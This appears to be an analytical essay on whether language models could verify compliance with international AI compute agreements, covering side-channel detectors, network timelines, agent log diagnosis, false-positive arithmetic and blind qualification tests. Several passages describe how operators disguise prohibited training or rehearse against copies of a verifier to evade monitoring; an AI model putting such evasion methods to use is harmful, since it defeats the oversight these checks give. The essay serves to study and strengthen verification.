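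A language model would also struggle with the volume of data. Nine readings a second from 16,384 chips add up to more than 300 billion over 25 days, so another program would have to summarise them first. A random forest should probably do the first pass because it needs less computing power. A language model might still be useful for comparing the summary with the code and the company's explanation, which a random forest cannot do.

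Authentic readings can still mislead if a company disguises the work itself. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the detector after each one. One family pads the training with idle time, and another makes it resemble cryptocurrency mining. They then tested the detector on each family without training it on that family. It detected at least 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 families. The designers of the hardest disguise had studied earlier versions of the detector. They mixed small training updates into ordinary inference, which reduced detection to 43%.

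A more specific check can recover some of that loss. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a random forest that works from the electric current a chip draws. Its detection rate on similar mixtures was 48% to 88%. A second test that looked for the moment of each model update raised the rate to at least 98%.

Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The training data were recordings of the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 during inference and idle time. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster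 of 16,384 chips would produce nearly 1,900 false alarms an hour, but one false alarm is too few to establish a rate.

These results come from one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool this detector. The detector learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings, and a second set determines how unusual a signal must be to raise an alarm. In one experiment, Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but kept it in the second. The detector then scored idle time as so unusual that the alarm threshold ended up too high to catch training. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

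This failure can happen without cheating if an inspector forgets to record a quiet period. Testing the detector on known training would expose the failure, since the working detector flagged 100% of such training and the broken one flagged 0.17%. An AI verifier that learned what a normal run looks like from a company's past logs could fail in the same way if those logs left out some routine activity.

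Hardware readings can also give a rough count of operations. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* adds live readings of power and utilisation to the usual calculation, which is based on chips, time and expected utilisation. A related project, *FLOP around and find out*, estimates the total from power, memory traffic and the traffic between two older Nvidia chips, after calibration on sample training runs. Neither method requires the training code. A reliable estimate would help with the 25-day log because it would cover everything the chips did, including work that the training program never reported.

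Hardware readings cannot show what a model was learning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a model answering questions about sport probably produces nearly the same chip activity as one answering questions about cybersecurity. The same should hold for training on permitted and forbidden text. The paper proposes comparing chip activity with a list of approved patterns and having inspectors read the code when nothing matches. An AI verifier could read the code, but training on a forbidden dataset might never trigger an inspection, because its chip activity could match an approved pattern.

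### A timeline from network traffic

Jiang and colleagues built LLMPrism, which reconstructs when each training step began and ended from the regular pattern in which chips training a model together exchange data. It does not use a language model. A cloud provider has run it since October 2024 on a platform whose customers keep their settings private.

The system first groups chips that send data to each other, assuming they belong to the same training run. It then works out how the developer divided the work. Chips that hold successive layers of a model pass along messages of a constant size, while chips that hold copies of the same layers exchange corrections in bursts of varying size. Each training step ends with one of these bursts, so the system can use them to separate the steps. Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of traffic was enough to identify every run and how its developer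 had divided the work. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%.

Such a timeline would give an auditor a count of steps that doesn't depend on the training log. If the log lists 937,500 steps but the network carried 2 million bursts, either the log omits some work or the run repeated many steps.

However, the method was designed for customers with nothing to hide from their provider, and in an inspection it could report two training jobs as one. The system merges two groups of chips into one run when they occupy exactly the same machines. This is usually right, because chips inside one machine communicate without using the network, but a company could run a second job on the same machines. The bursts also don't show the model's size or the contents of the data, so someone would still have to read the settings and the code.

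### Agents that diagnose training runs

Language models already help engineers find out why a training run is slow or has crashed. NVIDIA (2026) describes using AI agents to help operate its own clusters, and Huang and Gu describe similar work on AMD's clusters in detail. An engineer types a short question, such as why a certain job is slow, and Claude Code or a similar agent reads the logs, queries a database of hardware and network readings, and searches the source code. The agent follows written procedures that describe how senior engineers investigate such problems.

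An authentic log can contain false statements, so an AI verifier should not accept every line. In one case, a run on 24 machines stopped at step 71, and the program coordinating the machines stopped receiving signals from tasks 8 and 10 and reported that they had crashed. The agent noticed that task 8 had finished step 71 and then logged the message saying it had crashed, which a crashed program cannot do. The coordinator waits 15 minutes before it declares a task dead, so the agent checked the readings for those 15 minutes. Both machines had been drawing full training power with almost no network errors, as had a neighbouring machine that was not reported as crashed. The tasks had been training all along, and a fault in the signalling system had produced the false report. An auditor who accepted the report would have counted those chips as idle while they were working.

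Another case required the agent to combine logs, readings and code. Two runs had identical settings, but the one that resumed from a checkpoint was 1% slower. Chip activity, power and network errors all matched. The only difference was that the resumed run had about 35 program threads ready to run on each machine, instead of 18. The agent found in the logs that this run had set up two extra rounds of connections between chips. It then found the code that created these connections and never closed them. Engineers fixed that code and a related problem, which restored almost all the lost speed.

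An inspection would need this kind of reasoning, and the repair and the recovery of speed are good evidence that the diagnosis was correct. In the network case, removing the four bad machines also returned training to normal speed. The evidence is weaker in another case, where the agent blamed a gradual slowdown on a change in how the model divided work among its parts, because a related measurement jumped at the step where the slowdown began. That explanation is plausible, but Huang and Gu do not describe an experiment that confirmed it.

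We cannot calculate an error rate from these cases, because Huang and Gu chose five successes. They write that several were hard to trace to a cause at first and took repeated analysis and correction. The agent can fail when important readings are missing or when two faults overlap. Huang and Gu want people to confirm its advice before taking any important action.

As in most tests of root-cause analysis, the agent was also told what was wrong. It knew the software, and the engineers improve its procedures after each failed diagnosis. An AI verifier at an unfamiliar company would have none of these advantages, and if its first answer was wrong, it might never be corrected.

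Some tools look for silent faults, in which a run continues normally but the model learns incorrectly. TrainCheck, a research system, infers rules that hold in healthy runs and checks later runs against them. For example, copies of the same weights on different chips should stay identical. TrainCheck uses ordinary program analysis and no language model. Parties to an agreement could use similar rules to check that a run followed its declared procedure, but a run that used forbidden data could satisfy all of them.

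### What a direct test would need

None of these projects measured how often a language model correctly reconstructs an unfamiliar training run from its code and logs, and it is unclear whether any public benchmark does. The closest evidence comes from systems that do part of this task.

| Work | Uses a language model? | Task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and Li | Yes | Training or inference, and model size | No accuracy figure in Cankaya's account |
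| Huang and Gu | Yes | Causes of slow or failed runs | Five chosen successes |
| Rahman and Tajdari | No | Training or other work | 98.2% accuracy, 43% detection on the hardest disguise |
| Kimpson | No | Permitted or other work | All 188 hidden episodes detected on one chip |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | Timeline of training steps | Error within 0.3% |

The table gives measured accuracy only for the systems without a language model, which answer narrow questions about signals. The two language-model systems attempt something closer to an inspector's work.

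To build a benchmark for the whole task, researchers would need runs whose history they know for certain, which they could get most easily by training the models themselves. Training a model of the size Kimpson used on 3.4 billion tokens takes about two and a half hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation, so 1,000 different runs would need about 2,400 chip-hours. A university could afford that, and the researchers could vary the data, add restarts and branches, and switch some runs to reinforcement learning partway through.

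A benchmark built only from small runs would leave out much of the difficulty, because small runs use simple code and produce short logs with few crashes. It would also need some long logs from large clusters, containing a company's own names for its functions and datasets. At least some of these logs would have to be private, so that no model had seen them in training. A company could supply them and run the test on its own premises.

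The benchmark's questions should separate calculation from interpretation. When a question asks for a total number of operations, the scorers need to decide how close the answer must be. A 10% error is harmless if the run used half the permitted computing, but it could reverse the verdict if the run used 95%. When a question asks for an explanation, such as why a run took 25 days, the model should have to cite the records that support its answer. Otherwise it could get credit for lucky guesses, which Wang and colleagues found in tests of fault diagnosis.

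Some runs should have missing records, so that the correct answer is "unsure". The researchers should also report the score of a simple script that reads the settings file and multiplies the numbers. If the script does as well as the language model, the benchmark is only testing arithmetic.

The most informative cases would come in pairs. For example, two runs could have the same settings, number of steps and 25-day log, but the network was slow in one, and a second training job shared the chips in the other. A model that always attributed the delay to the network would be right about half of these runs but miss every violation.

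## Are the error rates low enough for a binding finding?

Whether the error rates are low enough depends on how rare violations are and on what happens after a model flags a possible one. If violations are rare and every flag counts as a binding finding of breach, most findings could be against innocent parties, even with a model far more accurate than those tested so far.

Suppose an AI verifier checks 10,000 training runs in a year, 10 of which broke the rules. It finds 60% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant runs.

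| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke a rule | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Compliant runs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 106 | 9,894 | 10,000 |

Only 6 of the 106 flags, or 5.7%, are correct. For 95% of flags to be correct, there could be at most 0.32 false flags alongside the 6 correct ones (6 / 6.32 = 95%). The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.32 / 9,990, or about 0.003%, which is one compliant run in 32,000. Better recall would help little, because a model that found all 10 violations would still need a false positive rate of about 0.005%.

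Measured error rates are far above the target. ReAgent, the best of three systems that compared research reports with their code, wrongly flagged 24% of the sound projects. In *FaulT-Bench*, the most careful of three agents reported a fault in a healthy computer network 11% of the time, about 3,500 times the target. A narrow question, such as whether a run used more than 10²⁵ operations, should produce far fewer mistakes than these tasks, but nobody has measured how many.

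### Why published precision doesn't give the answer

A model's published precision depends on the share of violations in its test. On a test of 100 runs that broke a rule and 100 that didn't, the same model would produce 60 true flags and one false one, for a precision of 98%. In the example above, where violations were rarer, only 5.7% of its flags were correct.

Converting precision to a false positive rate also requires a count of the items with nothing wrong, and the result depends on what counts as an item. Nine of Codex's 44 warnings on 24 open-source projects were mistakes. If a typical function has 25 lines, the projects contain about a million functions, and the false positive rate is about 0.0009% per function, well below the target. If the item is a whole project, the nine mistakes could have affected as many as nine of the 24, or 38%. That figure still isn't a proper false positive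 rate, because nobody knows which projects were free of flaws.

The parties need to know the error rate per verdict, because an inspected party faces consequences for the verdict. When a single verdict covers 40,000 functions, a tiny error rate per function can become a large error rate per verdict.

### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose another model examines only the 106 flagged runs, and it confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of the compliant runs. If its errors are independent of the first model's, 5.4 true flags and 1 false flag remain on average, so 84% of the remaining flags are correct. Recall drops from 60% to 54%.

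The gain disappears quickly if the second model tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, as models often do.

| Share of the false flags that the second model repeats | False flags left | Share of remaining flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 | 84% |
| 5% | 5 | 52% |
| 20% | 20 | 21% |
| 50% | 50 | 10% |
| 100% | 100 | 5% |

Every row is consistent with the second model having a false positive rate of exactly 1% across all 9,990 compliant runs, so finding out which row applies requires testing both models on the same runs.

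To reach 95%, the second check could repeat at most 0.3% of the first model's false flags. Another language model reading the same files seems unlikely to achieve this. A different kind of check, such as a program that recalculates the run's total compute, has a better chance because it doesn't depend on interpreting comments or inferring what a function is for.

### What each verdict is worth

False alarms make "breach" verdicts less reliable, and misses do the same to "compliant" verdicts. In the example, 9,890 of the 9,894 "compliant" verdicts (99.96%) are correct, but a machine that always answered "compliant" would be right 99.9% of the time. The inspecting party should care more about the 40% chance that a run that broke the rules is judged compliant.

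A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by the recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. A clean verdict multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the share of compliant runs that the model clears, here 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4. The table shows the results for different prior probabilities of a violation.

| Chance of a violation before the inspection | After a flag | After a clean verdict |
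|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 94% | 9% |
| 50% | 98% | 29% |

A flag is weak evidence against a run that nobody had reason to suspect, but strong evidence against one that a whistleblower had already reported. When suspicion is already serious, a clean verdict is much less conclusive than a flag. If an inspecting party began with a 50% suspicion, a clean verdict would lower it only to 29%.

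This is a reason to combine the model's verdicts with other evidence, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws its conclusions from what states report, what its own inspectors find, and outside material such as news reports and information from other states. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits the system's success to constantly comparing these sources. But the other evidence has to be independent, because a tip from an employee who read the same misleading log as the model adds little.

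Two states could test a model and agree on its recall and false positive rate. But they are unlikely to agree on how probable a violation was before the audit, because the accused state will always put that probability near zero.

### Can a model that misses violations still deter them?

Missing 40% of violations may matter less if a cheater has to escape detection many times. Cankaya makes this argument in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, using the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's idea of a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Cheating isn't worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 60% chance of detection, a loss of about 1.7 times the gain is enough.

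A secret programme that needed five forbidden training runs would face five inspections. If the model finds 60% of violations and its misses are independent, all five runs would go undetected about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But the runs would probably all break the same rule in the same way, and a model that misses a violation once may miss it again. The table compares independent misses with two kinds of blind spot, assuming in each column that the model finds 60% of violations overall and that the cheater hides every run the same way.

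| Inspections | Chance of escaping all of them if misses are independent | If the model can never recognise 20% of violations | If the model always misses the same 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% | 40% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% | 40% |

Real models have blind spots of this kind, as the Claude configuration that missed the same type of flaw in all five runs showed.

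Even the last column is too optimistic, because it assumes that the cheater picks a method blindly. Cankaya acknowledges that attackers can practise in secret on copies of the verification system. Since both parties have to approve the model, the inspected party would know which one to practise on. It could test a hundred ways of hiding an unlogged run and use one that the model never detected. The 60% average would then be almost no guide to the chance of catching that violation.

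The parties could make rehearsal harder by choosing at random among several models on the day. They could also deter cheating by allowing later inspections. In Cankaya's design, the inspected party keeps its records, and the inspecting party can demand a check of them long after the event. A disguise would then have to escape detection by models that don't exist yet. Because models are improving quickly, this might deter a cheater more than the current model's recall does.

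Deterrence also depends on someone acting on the flags. If the inspecting party investigates only one flag in ten because most are false, the chance of detection falls from 60% to 6%, and the loss from getting caught would have to be 17 times the gain to deter a violation. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s says that detection poses little risk to a state that expects no effective sanctions, and that states are very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would impose.

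Acting on every flag would fail for the opposite reason. If every flag were binding, a company that carried out 1,000 compliant runs a year would receive about ten false findings of breach at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding one forbidden run would raise the expected number only to 10.6, so the company would have little reason to comply. At the 0.003% rate, its risk of at least one false finding would be about 3% a year, or 27% over ten years.

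### What nuclear inspectors and courts accept

Nuclear inspectors plan for error rates similar to those in the worked example. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA lists detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels for deciding how many items to sample. It generally sets the false-alarm probability at a low value, such as 1%. The older booklet gives targets of 90–95% detection and less than 5% false alarms.

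The agency's detection probability combines the chance of selecting a faulty item with the chance of recognising it. If an AI verifier examined a random half of a company's runs and recognised 60% of the violations in them, it would have a 30% chance of catching a single forbidden run.

The IAEA's false alarm rates are for a statistical test that comes long before any accusation. Inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material that should be in a plant with the amount they measure. The two never match exactly, so inspectors look more closely only if the gap exceeds, say, two or three standard deviations of the expected measurement error. At three standard deviations, a plant that had diverted nothing would trigger an alarm about 0.3% of the time.

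According to the IAEA booklet, the agency's real false alarm rate was far below 5% because inspectors followed up each anomaly to rule out innocent causes. They carried out nearly 1,700 inspections in 1982. Every year they found many anomalies, usually caused by printing errors, measurement errors, faulty instruments or problems of interpretation, and resolved them all.

If inspectors cannot meet an objective, for whatever reason, the agency treats that as a possible anomaly rather than a clean result. The Director General must also tell the governing board when the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted nothing. This had happened twice by the time of the booklet, and both cases were later resolved. An AI agreement could treat repeated answers of "unsure" the same way, because otherwise a company could benefit from keeping records that no model could interpret.

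The IAEA estimates its measurement errors from a long history of paired readings by plant operators and nuclear inspectors, so it can choose a false alarm rate and calculate the threshold that produces it. Language models have no comparable history of reading training records, so no one can say in advance how far a stricter instruction would lower their false alarm rate.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that the agency adopted its official detection goals as provisional guidelines, not requirements. It inspected less often than the goals implied because it was short of money and member states resisted.

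A small percentage error can also hide enough material for a bomb. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms of plutonium enough that a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Cochran calculates that a plant reprocessing 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year has an accounting uncertainty of about 4 to 8 kilograms. A plant ten times as large could lose 8 kilograms in about a month without detection. Compute accounting has the same weakness. On a cluster that performs 10²⁷ operations a year, a 1% error is 10²⁵ operations, enough for an entire training run at the limit.

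States have nonetheless accepted imperfect verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. It cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as one that came fairly close, after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of activity.

Courts do not set a maximum error rate for forensic evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology warned that the false positive rate of fingerprint comparison could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. American courts still admit fingerprint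 evidence, but the jury also hears other evidence and the defence can question the examiner. The inspected party can't question a one-word verdict, and the error rate for the AI verifier's task is not yet known.

### Between ignoring a flag and acting on it

In both nuclear safeguards and the courts, people do a good deal of work between the first sign of trouble and the final decision. Baker and colleagues describe similar steps for AI agreements when the evidence is ambiguous. The inspecting party can first ask for clarification, preferably through a standing commission of experts like those in some arms control treaties. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the party can investigate the suspicious site or organisation more intensively, with extra samples and new tests.

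The later steps would burden the inspected party more. The parties could let the sealed computer release more than one bit, though a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm. They could let people read the records, starting with employees who already work with them and extending to the other side's inspectors if necessary. In an emergency, the inspecting party could demand that the company switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation.

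Harack and colleagues also suggest that human assessors could follow up when an automated check finds something wrong. Companies such as Microsoft and Huawei already let governments read source code in tightly controlled rooms. The drawback is that people can't be made to forget what they saw, whereas an operator can wipe a computer's memory after an inspection.

Following up on all 106 flags in the worked example would be manageable. At two days of a specialist's time per flag, it would take 212 working days, or about a year's work for one person. But Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of computing jobs a day, which would produce too many false flags to follow up. For every million compliant jobs screened each day, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false flags a day, and a rate of 0.003% would still produce about 30.

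Automated appeals could take over some of this work. In one design for a sealed auditor, the flagged party has a fixed period to submit evidence that clears it. The model examines this evidence inside the sealed computer, under instructions that both parties have signed. The flagged party might correct a typing error in its records and show that the flag disappears. It might also propose another question whose answer explains the flag, such as one showing that a suspicious name in the data belongs to one of its own products. The designers reason that if a flag is false, evidence to refute it must exist, and that only an innocent party will have it.

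That reasoning works well for simple factual mistakes but less well when the flag rests on judgement, because no document can prove that a training method isn't "novel". Evidence may also be missing through nobody's fault. For example, a company may have no record of why its chips stood idle for ten days.

Suppose appeals clear 95% of the false flags and mistakenly clear 10% of the true ones. Of the 106 flags, about five false and 5.4 true ones would remain, so just over half of the remaining flags would be correct. That is much higher than 5.7% but still far too low for a penalty. The agreement would also have to limit the number of appeals, because if each had an independent 10% chance of clearing a guilty party, three attempts would clear it 27% of the time.

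Harack and colleagues suggest another way to encourage cooperation, which is to keep a newly trained model encrypted until the inspecting party releases a key. The inspecting party could withhold the key if an inspection found discrepancies, giving the developer a strong reason to resolve them quickly. A false alarm would then cause a delay instead of a penalty, although even a month's delay could be expensive for a company racing its competitors.

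A binding finding is safest when an ordinary program can recalculate it. For example, if the language model flags that a run resumed from an earlier checkpoint, a short program can read both token counts from the records and calculate whether the total compute exceeded the limit. Both parties can inspect the program beforehand. The language model's false positive rate then matters little, because its flag only determines which records the program checks.

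Recalculating a fact is different from rerunning a model to see whether it repeats its verdict. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to making a neural network produce exactly the same output twice, such as random choices and differences in rounding, and describe a way to remove each one. With those obstacles removed, a mismatch between two runs would reveal tampering or a hardware fault. A rerun would not reveal a misreading, because the same model with the same files and the same random choices would misread them again.

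Compliance with many rules can't be checked by calculation, and a finding that no rule was broken rarely can be. A program can prove that one run exceeded the limit, but not that the auditing model missed no violations. When a finding depends on judgement, someone both parties trust would have to confirm the breach before the finding became binding. The model's flag could still start an investigation, even if most of its flags were wrong.

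### False alarms as cover

Using flags only as triggers makes each false alarm less harmful, but frequent false alarms could still damage an agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Rivals who receive a hundred baseless flags a year may also start to suspect that the other side is using them as an excuse to look around.

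Conversely, a cheater could pass off a real violation as another false positive. The company with 1,000 runs a year and a false positive rate of 1% would expect ten false flags a year, and in most years chance would put the number between about 4 and 16. One forbidden run would add at most one flag, which nobody could detect from the total. At a rate of 0.01%, the company would receive a false flag about once in ten years, so every flag would deserve attention.

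A company might even raise its own false alarm rate on purpose. It could write needlessly confusing code so that the verifier raises dozens of baseless flags and inspectors stop taking them seriously. Investigations that are expensive for the company would discourage this, and Baker and colleagues expect the expense to make companies more careful.

They also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, so that a party cannot commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones. Applying such penalties to unchecked flags would be unfair, since the honest company above would pay ten small fines a year. The penalties make more sense for cases that remain doubtful after an investigation.

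Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand for its typical false alarms and to agree on a procedure that always ends by attributing a flag to either technical error or malice. The proposal leaves open how to design a procedure that satisfies both sides. An agreement could avoid part of the problem by basing the consequences on the size of a breach instead of the motive, because a calculation can establish how far a run exceeded the limit but not whether the breach was intentional.

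## How could both parties be shown beforehand that the model is competent?

Neither state has reason to accept a model's verdicts until it has seen how often the model is wrong, and neither will trust a test that the other designed alone. They could run a qualification test together, using made-up records, where only the side that wrote a record knows the correct answer.

### A test that neither side controls

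The test relies on digital fingerprints, like those that Agentic Witnessing uses to detect altered files. A party can publish a file's fingerprint today and prove later that it has not altered the file. It doesn't have to show anyone the file until then, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the fingerprint.

1. The parties agree on the questions, the number of samples, the pass marks, how to score "unsure" and who settles disputes. Neither can then move the pass mark or demand another round because it dislikes the result.
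2. They fix the model, its instructions, its tools and its limits on time and cost, and publish a fingerprint of the whole package. This stops either party from tuning the model to the samples or using a different version in real inspections.
3. Each party secretly writes samples, some compliant and some violating. A sample is a complete set of code and logs, like the records in a real inspection. If only one party wrote violations, its coding style could give the answers away.
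4. Each party publishes a fingerprint of every sample together with its correct answer and a long random number. It can't change an answer after seeing how the model did. Without the random number, anyone who obtained the sample could try both possible answers and see which one produced the fingerprint.
5. The parties combine two more random numbers, one from each side, to choose which samples to run and in what order. Each commits to its number by fingerprint first, since otherwise the second to reveal could pick a convenient one. Neither side can then steer the selection, and the unused samples stay secret for later tests.
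6. A sealed computer checks the fingerprints, runs the model on every chosen sample and releases all the answers at once. Neither party can halt a test that is going badly.
7. The parties reveal the chosen samples, the correct answers and the random numbers. Both recalculate the fingerprints and count the errors, so neither has to trust the other's score.

A party could still submit an unfair sample. The inspecting party might write a violation that leaves no trace in the records, and the inspected party might label a real violation "compliant". Since the samples contain no real secrets, a neutral panel could examine any that either side disputes.

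The parties should also score each side's samples separately. The inspecting party has the most reason to write violations that are hard to detect, and the inspected party has the most reason to write compliant samples that look suspicious. The most informative results are therefore the model's recall on the inspecting party's violations and its false positive rate on the inspected party's compliant samples. If each state inspects the other, both have an interest in a model that makes neither kind of error.

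### How many samples?

Suppose a model's true recall is 90% and its misses are independent. The chance that it catches all of *n* planted violations is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 violations:

0.9²⁸ = 5.2%, and 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%.

If a model catches all 29, the result supports recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a model with lower recall would catch them all less than 5% of the time.

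If the model misses one of 29 violations, the supported recall falls to about 85%. To support 90%, the parties need 46 violations if they allow one miss and 61 if they allow two. They have to choose the number beforehand, because if they began with 29 and added 17 only after a miss, a model with 90% recall would have a 7% chance of passing.

All three tests in the table support recall of at least 90%, but the larger ones are fairer to a good model.

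| Planted violations | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with 95% recall | Chance of passing with 98% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

A model with 60% recall, like those in several of the codebase tests, would have less than one chance in a million of catching all 29. The parties might accept a lower standard, such as recall of at least 50%. Catching 59 of 100 violations would support that, and a model with 60% recall would catch at least that many about 62% of the time.

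A single recall figure can also hide poor recall on some kinds of violation. In Appen's test, models found most of the exposed passwords but few of the flaws in login sessions. To support 90% recall for each of ten kinds of violation, a model would have to catch all 29 samples of each kind, or 290 in total. A model with 99% recall on every kind would do this only about 5% of the time, so the test would have to allow some misses and use more samples.

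The calculation for false alarms is similar, but the numbers are much larger. The previous section's example required a false positive rate of about 0.003%. A model with exactly that rate would get through *n* innocent samples without a false alarm with probability (1 − 0.00003)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00003) ≈ 99,900,

or about 100,000 samples. If the model raises one false alarm in 100,000, the result supports only a rate below 0.0047%. Supporting 0.003% despite one false alarm takes about 158,000 samples. If flags only start an inquiry, the parties might accept a rate below 1%, which takes 299 innocent samples with no false alarm.

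Ensuring that 100,000 samples are independent and innocent is harder than finding the computing power to make them. At 2.4 chip-hours for each small training run, a cluster of 16,384 chips could produce them in about 15 hours. But 100,000 slight variations on 100 runs would amount to little more than 100 independent samples. Somebody also has to know that each sample is innocent, because a correct flag on an overlooked violation could be mistaken for a false alarm. At an hour per sample, checking them all would take one person about 50 years of work.

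The parties could avoid much of that checking with a trial period on real records. The sealed computer would release only the number of flags, and the flags would carry no consequences. If the model read 100,000 real jobs and flagged none, it raised no false alarms, even if a few of the jobs were violations. This measurement would still be valid if the company behaved unusually well during the trial. But a model that always answered "compliant" would also pass, so the parties would still need the planted violations to measure recall.

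### Blind tests for nuclear inspectors

Ultrasonic inspectors at American nuclear plants send sound into welds and look for echoes from cracks. The rules once prescribed their equipment and methods in detail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013) recounts that trials in the 1970s and early 1980s showed the inspections were less reliable than experts had thought. Inspectors at working plants had also missed large cracks that were already leaking. Researchers tried a better procedure with extra training, but blind tests found little improvement. In 1989 the engineering code for the plants added a requirement that inspectors prove they could find cracks.

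The candidate examines pieces of welded pipe without knowing how many flaws they contain. The examiners divide the welds into sections of at least 75 millimetres, leave the boundaries unmarked, and include at least twice as many sound sections as cracked ones. A candidate fails by missing too many cracks or by reporting too many in sound metal.

For piping, the flaws must be real cracks, because research showed that cracks return much weaker echoes than the machined notches inspectors used for calibration. Tests for one difficult kind of crack, caused by stress and corrosion, must include at least four examples cut from working plants.

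The number of cracks and the pass mark both vary. The table gives the chance that inspectors of different ability will pass the detection part.

| Pass mark | Inspector finds 50% of cracks | Finds 80% | Finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 91% | over 99% |

These tests screen out poor inspectors but do not establish a high detection rate. A score of 8 out of 10 shows, with 95% confidence, only that recall is at least about 49%. The designers accepted this because cracked specimens are expensive and candidates were expected to have extensive training and experience already. They also worried that too hard a test would leave the industry short of inspectors. An AI verifier has no comparable work history, and planted violations should be cheaper than cracked steel, so two states would have less reason to accept a test with only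 ten items.

The engineering code is much stricter about the inspection procedure itself. Before inspectors use a procedure, blind tests must show that it can find every flaw in the equivalent of three personnel tests, which means 30 out of 30 if each test has ten flaws. That is close to the 29 out of 29 derived above. An AI verifier resembles a procedure more than a person, because every copy of a fixed model has the same abilities and weaknesses.

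Cumblidge and D'Agostino analysed results from 2011 to 2014 in *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*. Depending on the test, 48% to 82% of candidates passed on their first attempt, and 73% to 100% passed within the three attempts allowed each year. EPRI, the industry research institute whose centre administers the tests, reports lower results, with experienced, certified inspectors rarely doing better than 50% on a first attempt.

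Cumblidge and D'Agostino estimated from the pass rates that qualified inspectors find at least 75–85% of cracks under test conditions. Retries, which the original design did not include, make the test easier to pass by luck. An inspector who finds half the cracks has about a 5% chance of passing an 8-out-of-10 test on one attempt, but about a 15% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The problem could be worse with models. If a developer submitted 20 slightly different models, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The parties should therefore count every attempt.

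Nobody can directly measure how well inspectors perform at real plants, because the true condition of the welds is unknown and real cracks are too rare for reliable statistics, as treaty violations probably would be. The NRC report describes a weld at the North Anna plant where an inspection missed stress corrosion cracks, five of which were discovered when workers prepared the weld for repair. It attributes the miss to several factors, including the probe design and the mock-up built for that site. Blind tests have improved inspections considerably, but a pass still only gives an estimate of performance at real plants, based on artificial conditions.

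### Flaws planted in real software

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, used planted flaws on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws without human help. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final, where each had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language-model use. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours.

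A February 2026 analysis of the competition, also titled *SoK*, describes its design using the organisers' database. The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program.

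Together, the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 22 planted flaws, or 37% (DARPA, 2024). The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

The 86% is a strong result, but it isn't a direct estimate of an AI verifier's recall. It counts a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so each system's own recall was probably lower. Thirty of the flaws were in code changes that the organisers pointed out, which left less code to search. The researchers also ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. A fuzzer would not detect a training run that left no log, because a missing log doesn't cause a crash.

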